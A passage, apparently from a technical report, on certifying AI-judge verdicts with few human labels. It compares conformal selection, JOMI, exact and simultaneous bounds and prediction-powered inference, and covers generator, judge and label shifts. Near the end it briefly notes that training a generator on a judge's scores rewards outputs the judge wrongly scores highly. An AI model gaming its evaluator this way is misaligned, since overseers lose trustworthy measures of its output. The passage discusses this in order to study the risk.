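The company can avoid most of this labeling because the cut-off depends only on scores. Jin and Ren show that when a selection rule ignores the labels, the reference set doesn't depend on them either. The prediction set uses only the misfits of the reference items, so the other calibration outputs don't need labels.

1. Score the pool, select the top 10, and note the score of the output ranked 11th.
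2. Have the judge score about 1,450 past outputs, without collecting any human labels.
3. Draw nine outputs at random from those that score above the cut-off, and have people label them.

This reduces the number of human labels from about 900 to nine. With three raters per label, the number of ratings falls from 2,700 to 27. The extra cost is the judge's time, which is usually much cheaper. The saving is a consequence of Jin and Ren's theorem, whereas their HIV-screening experiment used data that already had labels. It holds under these conditions:

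- The past outputs are exchangeable with the selected output, given the rest of the pool, before anyone picks out the high scorers. A folder of outputs that someone saved because they looked good would not qualify.
- The selection uses scores but not human labels, and doesn't depend on the order of the past outputs.
- The company labels every past output above the cut-off or a random subset of them. Raters can't skip the difficult ones.
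- The company fixes the misfit and the number of labels before it sees any labels.
- Raters judge these outputs as they would judge a random batch, so it is safer not to tell them that all of them scored highly.

The same procedure works for the exact bound with 22 labels, if the past outputs are also independent draws.

The number of past outputs above the cut-off varies by chance, but the company can keep it constant by taking the cut-off from the past outputs instead of the pool. For example, it could score 1,000 past outputs and select every new output that scores above the tenth-highest past output. Jin and Ren prove that the reference set then consists of the past outputs above that cut-off, so it always has nine items, while the length of the new list varies. Their result also holds conditional on the number selected, so the false coverage rate stays below α as well.

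### The minimum for conformal selection

With N calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule allows at most αk/m on a list of k outputs. The company therefore needs

N + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

Recertification needs at least 999 calibration outputs to certify 10 of 1,000 outputs at α = 0.10. It needs at least 99 to certify 100 of them, and 9,999 to certify only one. The same minimums apply to the e-value method and to the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for a fixed top-K list.

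Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, study how much power the rule loses when the user has only a sample of null cases (those that shouldn't be selected) instead of the exact distribution of null scores. If the rule can detect k good items using the exact distribution, it comes close to that power using a sample when the number of null examples is well above m/(αk), where m is the number of tests, and can fall short when the number is well below. In simulations with 1,000 tests and α = 0.20, this shift happened near the predicted sample sizes, which were 20 null examples when about 250 items were detectable and 625 when about eight were.

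There is also a proof that, when null examples are very few compared with the number of tests, no method can both control the FDR and match the ideal version's power for every distribution. This is a worst-case result, so a company with many clearly good outputs can still do well with few labels.

Mary and Roquain applied their method to galaxy detection, where the image data supplied 2.3 million null examples at no labelling cost. For an AI judge, a null example is an output that people have rejected, and the company has to pay raters to find it. If people reject 10% of outputs, finding 999 rejected ones takes about 10,000 labels. Jin and Candès avoid this cost by counting accepted calibration outputs in the denominator of the p-value, so all 999 labels count towards the minimum.

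Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) derive almost the same rule in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*. Their method decides which AI-written labels are safe to keep without human checking. Its p-values use only the n₀ calibration items that the model labelled wrongly, but the method relaxes the Benjamini–Hochberg level by the factor (N + 1)/(n₀ + 1). The n₀ + 1 cancels, which leaves the same requirement on the total number of labels.

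In one test on mathematics problems with a 5% target, the method kept 95% of the correct labels, compared with 43% for the strongest alternative. It can achieve such results with few human labels because the certified list is a large part of the pool, so these results aren't evidence that it could certify the top 1% with equally few labels.

Huang and colleagues also add a random number to each p-value, so the p-value can fall below 1/(N + 1). This relaxes the minimum number of labels but doesn't remove the need for them. Suppose the company has 99 labels and 1,000 pool outputs, 10 of which outscore every rejected calibration output, and no list of more than 10 passes. The standard rule certifies nothing at α = 0.10. The randomised rule certifies at least one output about 10% of the time, when some of the random numbers are small enough.

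#### Saving labels in conformal selection

A company can also save labels in conformal selection by fixing a score cutoff in advance, having people label only the calibration outputs above it, and counting the rest as bad. The FDR is still at most α, because the method treats some good outputs as bad but never treats a bad output as good. This follows from applying Jin and Candès's theorem to the altered labels.

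To certify 10 outputs from the pool of 1,000, the judge must still score 999 calibration outputs, but only about 10 of them will score as high as the outputs on the list. If the company sets its cutoff somewhat lower, to be safe, it might label 20. Labeling so few means it loses most of its chance of certifying a longer list.

#### Empty lists above the minimum

Even with enough labels to certify a list, the method may not certify one. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal selection on molecules whose core structures were new to the prediction model, using 428 labelled molecules for calibration. At a 10% target, the shortest possible list was about 2.3% of the pool, and the method selected nothing in 67% of the repetitions.

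The average FDP at that target was 13.9%, with an interval from 0% to 30.6%, which is consistent with the target. Since empty lists count as zero, the non-empty lists must have averaged about 42% wrong selections. That figure is imprecise because the interval is wide, but it shows that a company with few labels can get an empty list most of the time and a poor one otherwise. At a 20% target, the method selected 15.9 molecules on average, but the median was 5.5.

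### Labelling the winners themselves

The company can label all 10 outputs in its top 10 instead of using past outputs. It then knows which ones people reject and can remove them. For the same list, JOMI requires at least nine labels on past outputs, so it saves at most one label and gives the company a weaker statement. The exact bound requires 22 such labels.

For longer lists, the company can label a random sample of the winners. Suppose it draws s of the K winners and people accept all of them. If B of the K winners were bad, the probability of this would be

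C(K − B, s)/C(K, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To certify that at most 10 of 100 winners are bad, the company needs a sample large enough to make this probability at most 0.10 when B is 11. That takes 18 labels if people accept all of them, or 30 if they reject one. For a list of 10 with at most one bad output, it takes seven labels. For a list of 1,000 it takes 22, since a small sample from a long list behaves almost like independent draws.

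This check is valid because of the random draw, so it doesn't require exchangeability with past data. The company can choose the judge and the list in any way, as long as both are final before the draw. The check also bounds the number of bad outputs in this particular list, whereas the exact bound on past outputs limits the expected rate of bad outputs among those that score this high.

The simultaneous bound of Song and colleagues is the most demanding for short lists, because it must allow for bad outputs that all happened to fall in the pool. To certify the top K at level α, the chance that the αK + 1 highest-scoring bad outputs are all in the pool must be at most δ:

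(m/(m + N))^(αK + 1) ≤ δ.

This gives a minimum of about 2,160 calibration outputs for the top 10 and about 230 for the top 100. A real bound needs more, because it must also hold at the other cut-offs. The curve behind the bound depends only on N, m, δ and the chosen statistic, so the company can simulate it for several values of N before paying for any labels.

The table compares the minimums for m = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.10. The figures for JOMI and the exact bound with random labels are averages because the number of labels that land above the cut-off varies.

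| Method | Random labels, top 10 | Random labels, top 100 | Labels if people see only high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOMI | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Exact bound | 2,200 | 220 | 22 |
| Conformal selection | 999 | 99 | about 10 |
| Simultaneous bound | at least 2,160 | at least 230 | about 22 |
| Random sample of the winners | 7 | 18 | same |
| Every winner | 10 | 100 | same |

If raters label only high-scoring outputs, the number of labels needed hardly depends on the length of the list. A guarantee that holds on average needs about 1/α labels near the top, and one that holds with probability 1 − δ needs a little over twice as many. Sampling the winners requires no more labels than the exact bound and fewer assumptions, so it is the better choice whenever raters can see the list before the company uses it.

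Past outputs are more useful when there is no time for raters to label the winners first. A company that answers customers within seconds can label past outputs in advance and reuse the labels for next week's list. It may need new labels if the cut-off moves, because a higher cut-off leaves fewer labelled outputs above it, and a lower one lets in outputs from a range that nobody has labelled. Reusing labels also means that an unlucky set affects every list that relies on it.

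In the running example, the company has 500 random labels from its pool of 10,000, about five of them in the top 100. These five are a random sample of the top 100. If the company draws another 13 at random from the rest of the top 100 and people accept all 18, it can certify that at most 10 of the top 100 are bad. It must choose the sample size of 18 before looking at the first five labels. For the top 1,000, it already has about 50 labels and may need no more.

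### Can judge scores replace some of the labels?

Judge verdicts are cheap, so a company might hope to combine thousands of them with a few human labels. Statisticians do this with prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's average. For an acceptance rate, the basic estimate is

(judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled outputs) + (average of human label minus judge verdict on labelled outputs),

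where "accept" counts as 1 and "reject" as 0. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but the human labels still limit its precision.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how much such methods can save. They define the saving as the factor by which a company would have to multiply its human labels to get the same precision without the judge. For accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased estimate that uses only the verdicts and labels can achieve a factor above

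1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This holds even with unlimited judge verdicts.

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor at most two, if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own acceptance rate. Suppose people accept 95% of a model's answers and the judge agrees with people on 93%. The judge is then wrong about 7% of the answers, more than the 5% that it is supposed to find as bad, and 100 human labels with its help are worth at most 200 without it.

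High agreement doesn't guarantee that the company will need fewer human labels. Suppose people accept 90% of answers and the judge accepts a random 90%. The two agree 82% of the time and the judge's acceptance rate is exactly right, but its verdicts don't help identify which answers are good. Because the judge's verdicts have zero correlation with people's, the company needs as many human labels as before.

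Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With binary verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when the strongest judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and it was often well below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. These judges are now old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

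Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four.

#### Why the saving is smaller at the top

A judge accepts all of its top-ranked outputs, so its verdicts on them are constant and can't reduce the number of labels needed. Its scores still vary, for example between 0.97 and 0.99, but they may be poor predictors of which outputs people would reject. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27 between judge and reference scores within prompts. At that correlation, the factor would be only 1.08, and the company would save about 7% of its labels.

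Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to estimates of an average from a uniform random sample. It doesn't rule out the saving from labelling only outputs above the cut-off, where the judge's scores determine what people see. In the example with the top 10 of 1,000, this cuts the labels needed by a factor of 100. Using the judge to choose which outputs raters label therefore saves far more labels than using its verdicts in place of theirs.

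#### Using many judges

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) asks whether a limited number of labels is more useful with a few accurate judges or with a large panel. The method combines the judges' votes into one probability and uses labelled pairs of answers to correct it. Even weak judges can help. A judge right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse the first judge's votes.

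Li scores the probabilities by their average log loss, which is lower when the method gives the correct answer a higher probability. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers, the full panel of 104 judges reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. The loss fell sharply at around 30 labels, but Li attributes this to the particular correction method, so 30 isn't a general minimum.

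These losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy that Li reports. A pair adds at least 0.69 to the total loss whenever the combined probability favours the wrong answer, so an average loss of 0.01 allows errors on at most 1.4% of pairs. Before correction, the full panel was wrong on 6.4% of pairs in RewardBench. On JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks, it was wrong on 26%, yet the corrected loss of 0.016 allows errors on at most 2.3%. Correcting a single probability normally keeps the pairs in the same order and rarely removes that many errors. Possibly, nearly all the correct answers had the same position in the data, in which case the correction could achieve a low loss with little information from the judges. Until someone resolves this, the fourfold saving is weak evidence.

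A better combined score could put fewer bad outputs at the top, which would make it easier to pass with the minimum number of labels. But a lower loss doesn't certify the list, and the company can't certify it with the same labels that trained the score. With 75 labels for training and 22 for the exact bound, the company would need 97 in total.

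## What share of outputs remains certified?

A company may have enough labels to certify only a small share of its outputs. Besides the number of labels, that share depends on how often the judge agrees with people, how well its confidence separates agreements from disagreements, and how strict the error level is.

Overall agreement sets a ceiling. Suppose the judge agrees with people on a fraction A of all outputs. At least 1 − α of the certified outputs must be agreements, and only A are available, so

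certified share ≤ A/(1 − α).

A judge that agrees with people on 78% of outputs can certify at most 78/85 of them, or about 92%, at α = 0.15. It would reach that limit only if it certified every right verdict and the 8% left out were all wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to agreement, about 22% of the verdicts above any threshold would be wrong, and it could certify almost nothing.

### Whole lists and shortened lists

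JOMI and the exact bound each certify either all of a fixed top-K list or none of it. With 50 reference labels and a true disagreement rate of 5%, JOMI certifies the list for 90% of calibration sets and the exact bound for 28%. For a list of 1,000 answers, JOMI therefore certifies 900 and the exact bound 280, on average across calibration sets.

Selective evaluation and conformal selection can shorten the list until the labels support certifying it, so the company can often keep part of a list that would fail as a whole. This works well when most of the judge's errors are lower in the ranking. If the judge gives the worst answers the highest scores, as in the example of the 20 overrated answers, shortening the list raises the list's disagreement rate.

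### What a guarantee costs

Jung and colleagues set the early benchmark for AI judges with a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They calibrated on 500 labelled pairs with δ = 0.10 and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits. The target was 90% agreement on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries, and 85% on ChatArena, a set of about 5,200 comparisons of chatbot answers.

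| Method | TL;DR: certified share | TL;DR: runs that met 90% | ChatArena: certified share | ChatArena: runs that met 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold fitted to the labels without a statistical margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
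| Chain of three judges with the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold equal to the target keeps most verdicts but misses the target because the judge is overconfident. Fitting the threshold to the labels removes this bias, but without a margin for chance it still misses the target about half the time. The chain with the exact bound met the target far more often and kept about as many verdicts. On ChatArena, GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the certified verdicts, and cheaper models made the rest.

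On Auto-J, a benchmark that also allows ties, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only 63.2% of pairs. The chain certified 42.6% of the pairs at a target of 80% agreement.

The certified share on ChatArena may be too high for 500 labels. If 63.2% of the calibration pairs, or about 316, pass the threshold, the exact bound at α = 0.15 allows disagreement on at most 12% of them. Agreement on new pairs should then average about 88%, but Jung and colleagues report 85.8%. They also divided δ among three judges, which should have made the rule even stricter. A stricter threshold would have certified fewer pairs.

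#### People also disagree about the uncertified pairs

Jung and colleagues checked whether the judges abstained on comparisons that people also find difficult. They collected three to five human labels for each of 600 ChatArena pairs and measured the share of annotators who chose the majority answer. With a target of 90% agreement, this share averaged 0.902 for pairs the judges evaluated and 0.815 for pairs on which they abstained. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the two answers in a pair were in length or wording.

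Random votes from so few annotators would already give an average majority share of about 0.69 to 0.75, so the difference is larger than it looks. Some of the abstentions therefore fall on questions with no clear human verdict to match, which leaves the certified pairs easier than the full set. A company that trains a model only on certified comparisons would leave out many of the contested ones.

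### How the share changes with the error level

In SCOPE, published in February 2026, Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs without ties from each benchmark, calibrated on half, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows their MT-Bench results alongside those from a ChatArena test by Jung and colleagues, in which the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots. The columns use different data, so they show how each share changes with the error level but don't rank the judges.

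| Error level α | Jung and colleagues' chain, ChatArena | Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 20% | 72.1% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 15% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 31.8% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 5% | not reported | 1.8% | 7.2% |

Raising the error limit from 10% to 15% more than doubles the certified share for Qwen2.5-7B, but about 19% of the added verdicts are wrong. Errors rise from about 2.5% of all pairs (24.6% × 0.10) to about 8.3%, so the extra 31% of pairs contain errors equal to 5.9% of the total. The same calculation gives error rates of about 22% for the chain and 26% for Llama-3.1-70B. A company deciding whether to relax its limit should look at these rates, because the new average also includes the more accurate verdicts certified at 10%.

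The share certified also depends on the benchmark. At α = 0.10, the share of pairs certified across Badshah and colleagues' four judges ranged from 43.0% to 58.3% on Chatbot Arena and from 59.4% to 98.3% on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions on reasoning, mathematics and code, it was 2.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 11.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. The 2.3% is an average with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, so a single calibration would not typically give that share.

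A share close to 100% can mean the judge hardly needed to abstain. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained specifically to compare answers, certified 99.6% of RewardBench pairs. It already agreed with the labels on 90.4% of all pairs, slightly more than the 90% target. On MT-Bench, where its overall agreement was 77.6%, it certified 38.0%.

#### More labels and cleaner labels

More calibration labels raise the certified share, but the gains shrink. For Qwen2.5-7B on Chatbot Arena, the share rose from 25.9% with 50 labels to 37.5% with 200 and 43.4% with 1,000. For all 12 judge-benchmark pairs, the share with 200 labels was within six percentage points of the share with 1,000. As with conformal selection, so few labels are enough only because the certified list is a large part of the pool.

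Errors in the labels can reduce the certified share more than a shortage of labels does. Badshah and colleagues randomly flipped some of the calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. With 5% flipped, Llama-3.1-70B's certified share on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 2.2%. At that noise level, even a perfect judge would disagree with 10% of the labels, which is already the full error rate allowed at α = 0.10.

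Taking a majority vote among raters can reduce this loss. If each of three raters independently gives a wrong label 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the raters share a misunderstanding.

### How much depends on the confidence measure

Badshah and colleagues measure confidence by presenting each pair to the judge in both orders and averaging its preference probabilities. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the two results partly cancel and the measured confidence falls. The table shows the shares on MT-Bench at α = 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

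| Judge | Agreement on all pairs | AUROC | Ceiling, A/(1 − α) | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 0.685 | 82% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.6% | 0.777 | 85% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.4% | 0.729 | 87% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.7% | 0.744 | 85% | 54.3% |

Qwen2.5-14B agrees with people only about three percentage points more often than Qwen2.5-7B, but its certified share is twice as large. Its confidence also separates right verdicts from wrong ones much better, as measured by AUROC. AUROC does not fully determine the certified share, though. Llama-3.1-70B has a lower AUROC than Qwen2.5-14B but has more certified pairs. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while the certified share at a strict error level depends mostly on how many errors are among the highest-confidence verdicts.

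The share certified also depends on the confidence measure. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, SCOPE certified 24.6% of pairs, while a simpler method that fits a threshold without a statistical margin certified only 10.2%. Badshah and colleagues gave the simpler method the judge's probability from a single order, whereas SCOPE asks in both orders. Most of the gain must come from this difference, because leaving out the margin should certify at least as many pairs when the confidence values are the same.

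#### Comparing the average guarantee with the exact bound

Badshah and colleagues also ran the method of Jung and colleagues on MT-Bench at α = 0.10. It certified between 17.1% and 22.6% of pairs, compared with 24.6% to 54.3% for SCOPE. The dataset and target match, but the confidence measures differ. Badshah and colleagues' version used the votes of five simulated annotators, so confidence could only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and few pairs without a unanimous vote could pass the threshold. Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, which allows much finer thresholds.

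The exact bound can itself lower the share of verdicts that remain certified. If 500 of the 1,000 calibration pairs pass the threshold, SCOPE allows 49 disagreements, or just under 10%, while the exact bound at δ = 0.10 allows about 8%. That two-point difference could remove many verdicts, since Llama-3.1-70B's share falls from 54.3% at an error level of 10% to 7.2% at 5%. To estimate the loss fairly, both rules would need to use the same confidence values.

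Chatbot Arena allows only a rough comparison. At α = 0.10, Jung and colleagues' chain certified 31.8%, less than any of the four SCOPE judges. But that result used a different sample of conversations, half as many labels, and calibration pairs from different chatbots. Its guarantee also applies to the specific calibration set used, rather than on average across calibration sets.

### Letting the judge consult other evidence

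A judge can raise its certified share by gathering more information before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, published in August 2026, a judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is not confident enough, it reads the top three web search results and tries again under a second threshold. The tests used four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters and 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each of 100 random splits set aside half the questions for calibration.

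These are the certified shares for Qwen3-14B, the largest judge, at δ = 0.05.

| Questions | Answers written by | α = 0.10, with search | α = 0.20, with search | α = 0.20, memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 100% | 84% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 51% | 12% |
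| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 4% | 77% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 86% | 35% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 53% | 24% |

Search helped most where the judge could certify little from memory, but it increased the judge's uncertainty for 14% to 29% of questions. The certified share also depends on which model wrote the answers. At α = 0.10, the same judge certified 89% of its verdicts on PopQA answers from Qwen3-8B but only 4% on those from Llama-3.1-70B.

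The guarantee for these shares is weaker than the formula suggests. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results use the pair that certified the most calibration answers, out of up to a million combinations. The paper includes a version with a Bonferroni correction, which for a million combinations would require at least 160 accepted answers, even with no disagreements, to certify anything at α = 0.10, compared with 29 without it. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all configurations, but this does not show how many individual splits exceeded the target.

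These results measure agreement with a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rather than with people. Qwen2.5-7B decided whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the study counted the judge's verdict as correct if it matched that decision.

#### Panels of judges

Another option is to combine several judges. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, tested panels of judges on 1,800 pairs of dialogue responses with human preference labels. Four open models each answered the same 300 dialogue contexts, and annotators compared every pair of responses to each context.

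The simplest panels average the judges' scores or take a majority vote with one confidence threshold for all judges. This works when the judges are copies of one model with different prompts. It works less well when they are different models, because a strong preference may produce a much smaller difference in probability in one model than in another. At a shared threshold, the model with the smaller differences almost always abstains.

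Cheng and colleagues therefore find a separate threshold for each judge and then multiply them all by a common factor. They choose that factor on the calibration set using the same majority vote as in deployment, which keeps the guarantee valid. Among the methods with a valid guarantee, this one accepted the most pairs in all three types of dialogue.

Their error level, however, limits wrong verdicts as a fraction of all pairs, including abstentions, which count as correct. With 500 calibration labels and α = 0.10, the rule allows 49 wrong verdicts however many pairs the panel judges. If it judges 250 of the 500, nearly 20% of its verdicts can be wrong. SCOPE would allow 24 wrong verdicts among the same 250. This method's acceptance rate therefore can't be compared with the other studies' certified shares at the same α.

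### Choosing one answer from ten

In most of these tests, the judge compares two answers or grades one. The tests by Li and colleagues, published in August 2026, are closer to best-of-n because the judge picks the human favourite from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. Li and colleagues used about 3,000 prompts for each combination of dataset and number of candidates, with half for calibration. They set δ = 0.10 and used 1,000 random splits.

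With ten candidates and a target of 81% agreement, their two-stage method certified these shares with its best confidence measure:

| Judge | Agreement without abstaining | Certified share | Agreement on certified prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31–40% | 40–49% | 85–87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48–54% | 58–66% | 87–89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54–60% | 64–72% | 88–90% |

The ranges cover the summarisation dataset TL;DR and three datasets of chatbot answers. On TL;DR with Qwen2.5-72B as judge, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 reduced the single-stage method's success rate from 82% to 50%. The two-stage method's success rate stayed at 91% or above.

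The certified shares in the table seem too high given the agreement rates. On TL;DR, GPT-OSS-120B picked the human favourite for 58% of all prompts. The two-stage method certified 70% of prompts with 89% agreement, which means the judge picked the human favourite for at least 62% of all prompts. All 12 combinations of judge and dataset show the same discrepancy. This could happen only if the judge picks different and better answers once it has a shortlist, but the method as described measures the lead of the judge's existing favourite.

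The figures stay within this limit under a simpler confidence measure, the difference in average probability between the two leading answers. With that measure, GPT-OSS-120B certified 57% to 65% of prompts. Those shares are safer to rely on, although reaching them also requires the judge to be remarkably good at recognising its own errors.

Li and colleagues also tested chains of judges on TL;DR with ten candidates. A chain from Llama-3-8B through Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B certified 81% of prompts, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. These chains use the same two-stage method, so their shares are uncertain in the same way.

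### Do these shares apply to top-ranked outputs?

None of the five studies ranked a pool by score, kept the highest-scoring outputs and measured human agreement on those. All five split their data randomly into calibration and test sets. The tests by Li and colleagues come closest, because each verdict is about an answer the judge ranked first among several. But the label records whether people liked that answer best, not whether they would accept it, and the study did not keep only the highest-scoring winners across prompts.

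A judge can also be confident in a verdict without giving the answer a high score. It can be very confident that one bad answer is better than another, so a certified comparison doesn't show that the winner is acceptable. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a judge could reach a high certified share on a weak model's answers by confidently rejecting most of them.

Even for outputs selected by confidence, the limit on disagreement applies to the certified group as a whole, so disagreement could be higher among its most confident outputs. The results at strict error levels give some indirect evidence about those outputs. With 1,000 calibration labels and α = 0.05, SCOPE can certify a list if the 20 most confident verdicts, or 2% of the calibration set, are all correct. Qwen2.5-7B's average share on MT-Bench was only 1.8%, so in at least some splits the method certified nothing, and people must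 have disagreed with at least one of the judge's 20 most confident verdicts. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 7.2%. For these two judges, both released in 2024, very high confidence did not rule out disagreement with people. Newer judges may make fewer such errors, but a company can find out only from human labels on its own highest-scoring outputs.

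## Which changes in the outputs, the judge or the labels break the guarantee?

Almost every certificate described so far assumes that the calibration items and the new ones are exchangeable, but companies often replace the model that writes the answers, reword the judge's instructions or hire new raters. Such changes can affect how often each kind of output occurs, or how often people accept an output of that kind. If only the mix of outputs changes, the company can sometimes correct for it with the labels it already has. If people's verdicts change too, the old labels no longer reflect which outputs people accept.

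### A new generator

Suppose the company switches to a cheaper generator (the model that writes the answers), and the new one writes more bad answers. The certificate can fail even if the judge treats good and bad answers exactly as before. For example, suppose 50% of good answers and 10% of bad ones score above the cut-off. If people accept 90% of all answers, about 2% of those above the cut-off are bad. If people accept only 60%, nearly 12% are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that, in general, such shifts affect methods that assume a given verdict always implies the same probability that an answer is good. If the judge's error rates are stable, the company can estimate the new share of good answers from the judge's new acceptance rate and redo the calculation.

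Those error rates can differ a lot between generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured them with Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that guesses has a J of 0. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics the difference was smaller and could have been chance.

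If the judge accepted 90% of correct answers from both models, and 80% of answers were correct, these values of J would mean that 13% of the accepted Qwen answers and 18% of the accepted Gemma answers were wrong. Correcting for the judge's errors with labels from another generator can make the estimate worse, because the standard correction divides by J. At a J of 0.09, an error of one percentage point grows to about 11 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing calibration labels between two models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order.

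Jung and colleagues tested their guarantee on chatbots absent from the calibration set. They split ChatArena into two parts with no chatbots in common, drew the calibration pairs from one and tested on the other. Over 1,000 random splits, the judges met the target in 90.7% to 100% of runs, for targets from 70% to 90% agreement, but the certified share fell from 63.2% to 55.4% at a target of 85%.

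The result is encouraging but limited. At the 90% target, agreement averaged 90.1%, and with so little margin one would expect far more than 9.3% of runs to fall below the target by chance. The random split also draws the seen and unseen chatbots from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence about a quite different kind of generator. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on outputs produced by attacks on a model's safety training, and found that the judges were consistently poor at separating harmful outputs from harmless ones.

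The test also doesn't cover optimisation against the judge. Nobody had trained these chatbots to score well with Jung and colleagues' judges, or picked their answers for high scores. The judges' mistakes on unseen chatbots were therefore incidental, whereas training a generator on a judge's scores rewards it for outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

### Weighting the old labels

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, extend conformal selection to cases where only the mix of outputs has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Each output x gets the weight

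w(x) = (frequency of outputs like x in the new pool) / (their frequency in the population behind the calibration set).

If W is the total weight of the calibration outputs and w_j is the weight of pool output j, its p-value becomes

p_j = (w_j + total weight of the rejected calibration outputs that outscore j) / (W + w_j).

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The method assumes that people's verdicts on a given output follow the same distribution as before. This is plausible if x is the full text and the raters and their instructions stay the same. But nobody can estimate how common a particular 200-word answer is, so the company has to base the weights on a few features, such as topic, length and judge score. It must then assume that, among outputs with the same features, people accept the same share of new outputs as old ones. Fiedler's results give reason to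 doubt this assumption.

Weighting also makes the labels go less far. Suppose 450 of the 500 calibration answers are about billing and 50 are about technical problems, but the new pool is half and half. Billing answers get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and technical answers a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. A standard measure of effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

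which is 180 here, so the company has lost almost two thirds of its labels. If the new pool contains only technical questions, the effective size is 50. The shortest list that conformal selection can certify from 9,500 answers at α = 0.10 then grows from 190 to 1,863. If the old data contained no technical questions at all, the weights would be undefined and the method couldn't be used.

Unequal weights can also break the PRDS condition, which the original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule required. Jin and Candès prove that the rule still controls the FDR in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded. For exact control with a finite set, they compute a separate list length for each pool output and then trim the list, much as Bai and Jin do when choosing among judges.

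The company will usually have to estimate the weights. If each estimate is within a factor γ of the true weight, the FDR in a large pool is at most about γ²α. With α = 10%, estimates off by a factor of 1.5 could therefore raise the FDR to about 22.5%.

In their HIV-screening test, Jin and Candès made molecules with high predicted activity more likely to enter the calibration set. Across 200 runs, the FDR stayed at or below targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from chance variation. They knew the weights because they had created the shift themselves. A company also knows the weights if it deliberately labelled low-confidence answers more often, but not if it has bought a new generator.

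### A larger n

If the company calibrated on the winners of 16 answers and now generates 64, the new winners have higher scores, so they are not exchangeable with the old ones. This shift is one of the easiest to repair because the same model writes the answers.

If the model draws its answers independently and scores don't tie, the weights follow from a short calculation. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers to the prompt that score below the old winner. The weight of that winner is

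(64/16) × u^(64 − 16) = 4u⁴⁸.

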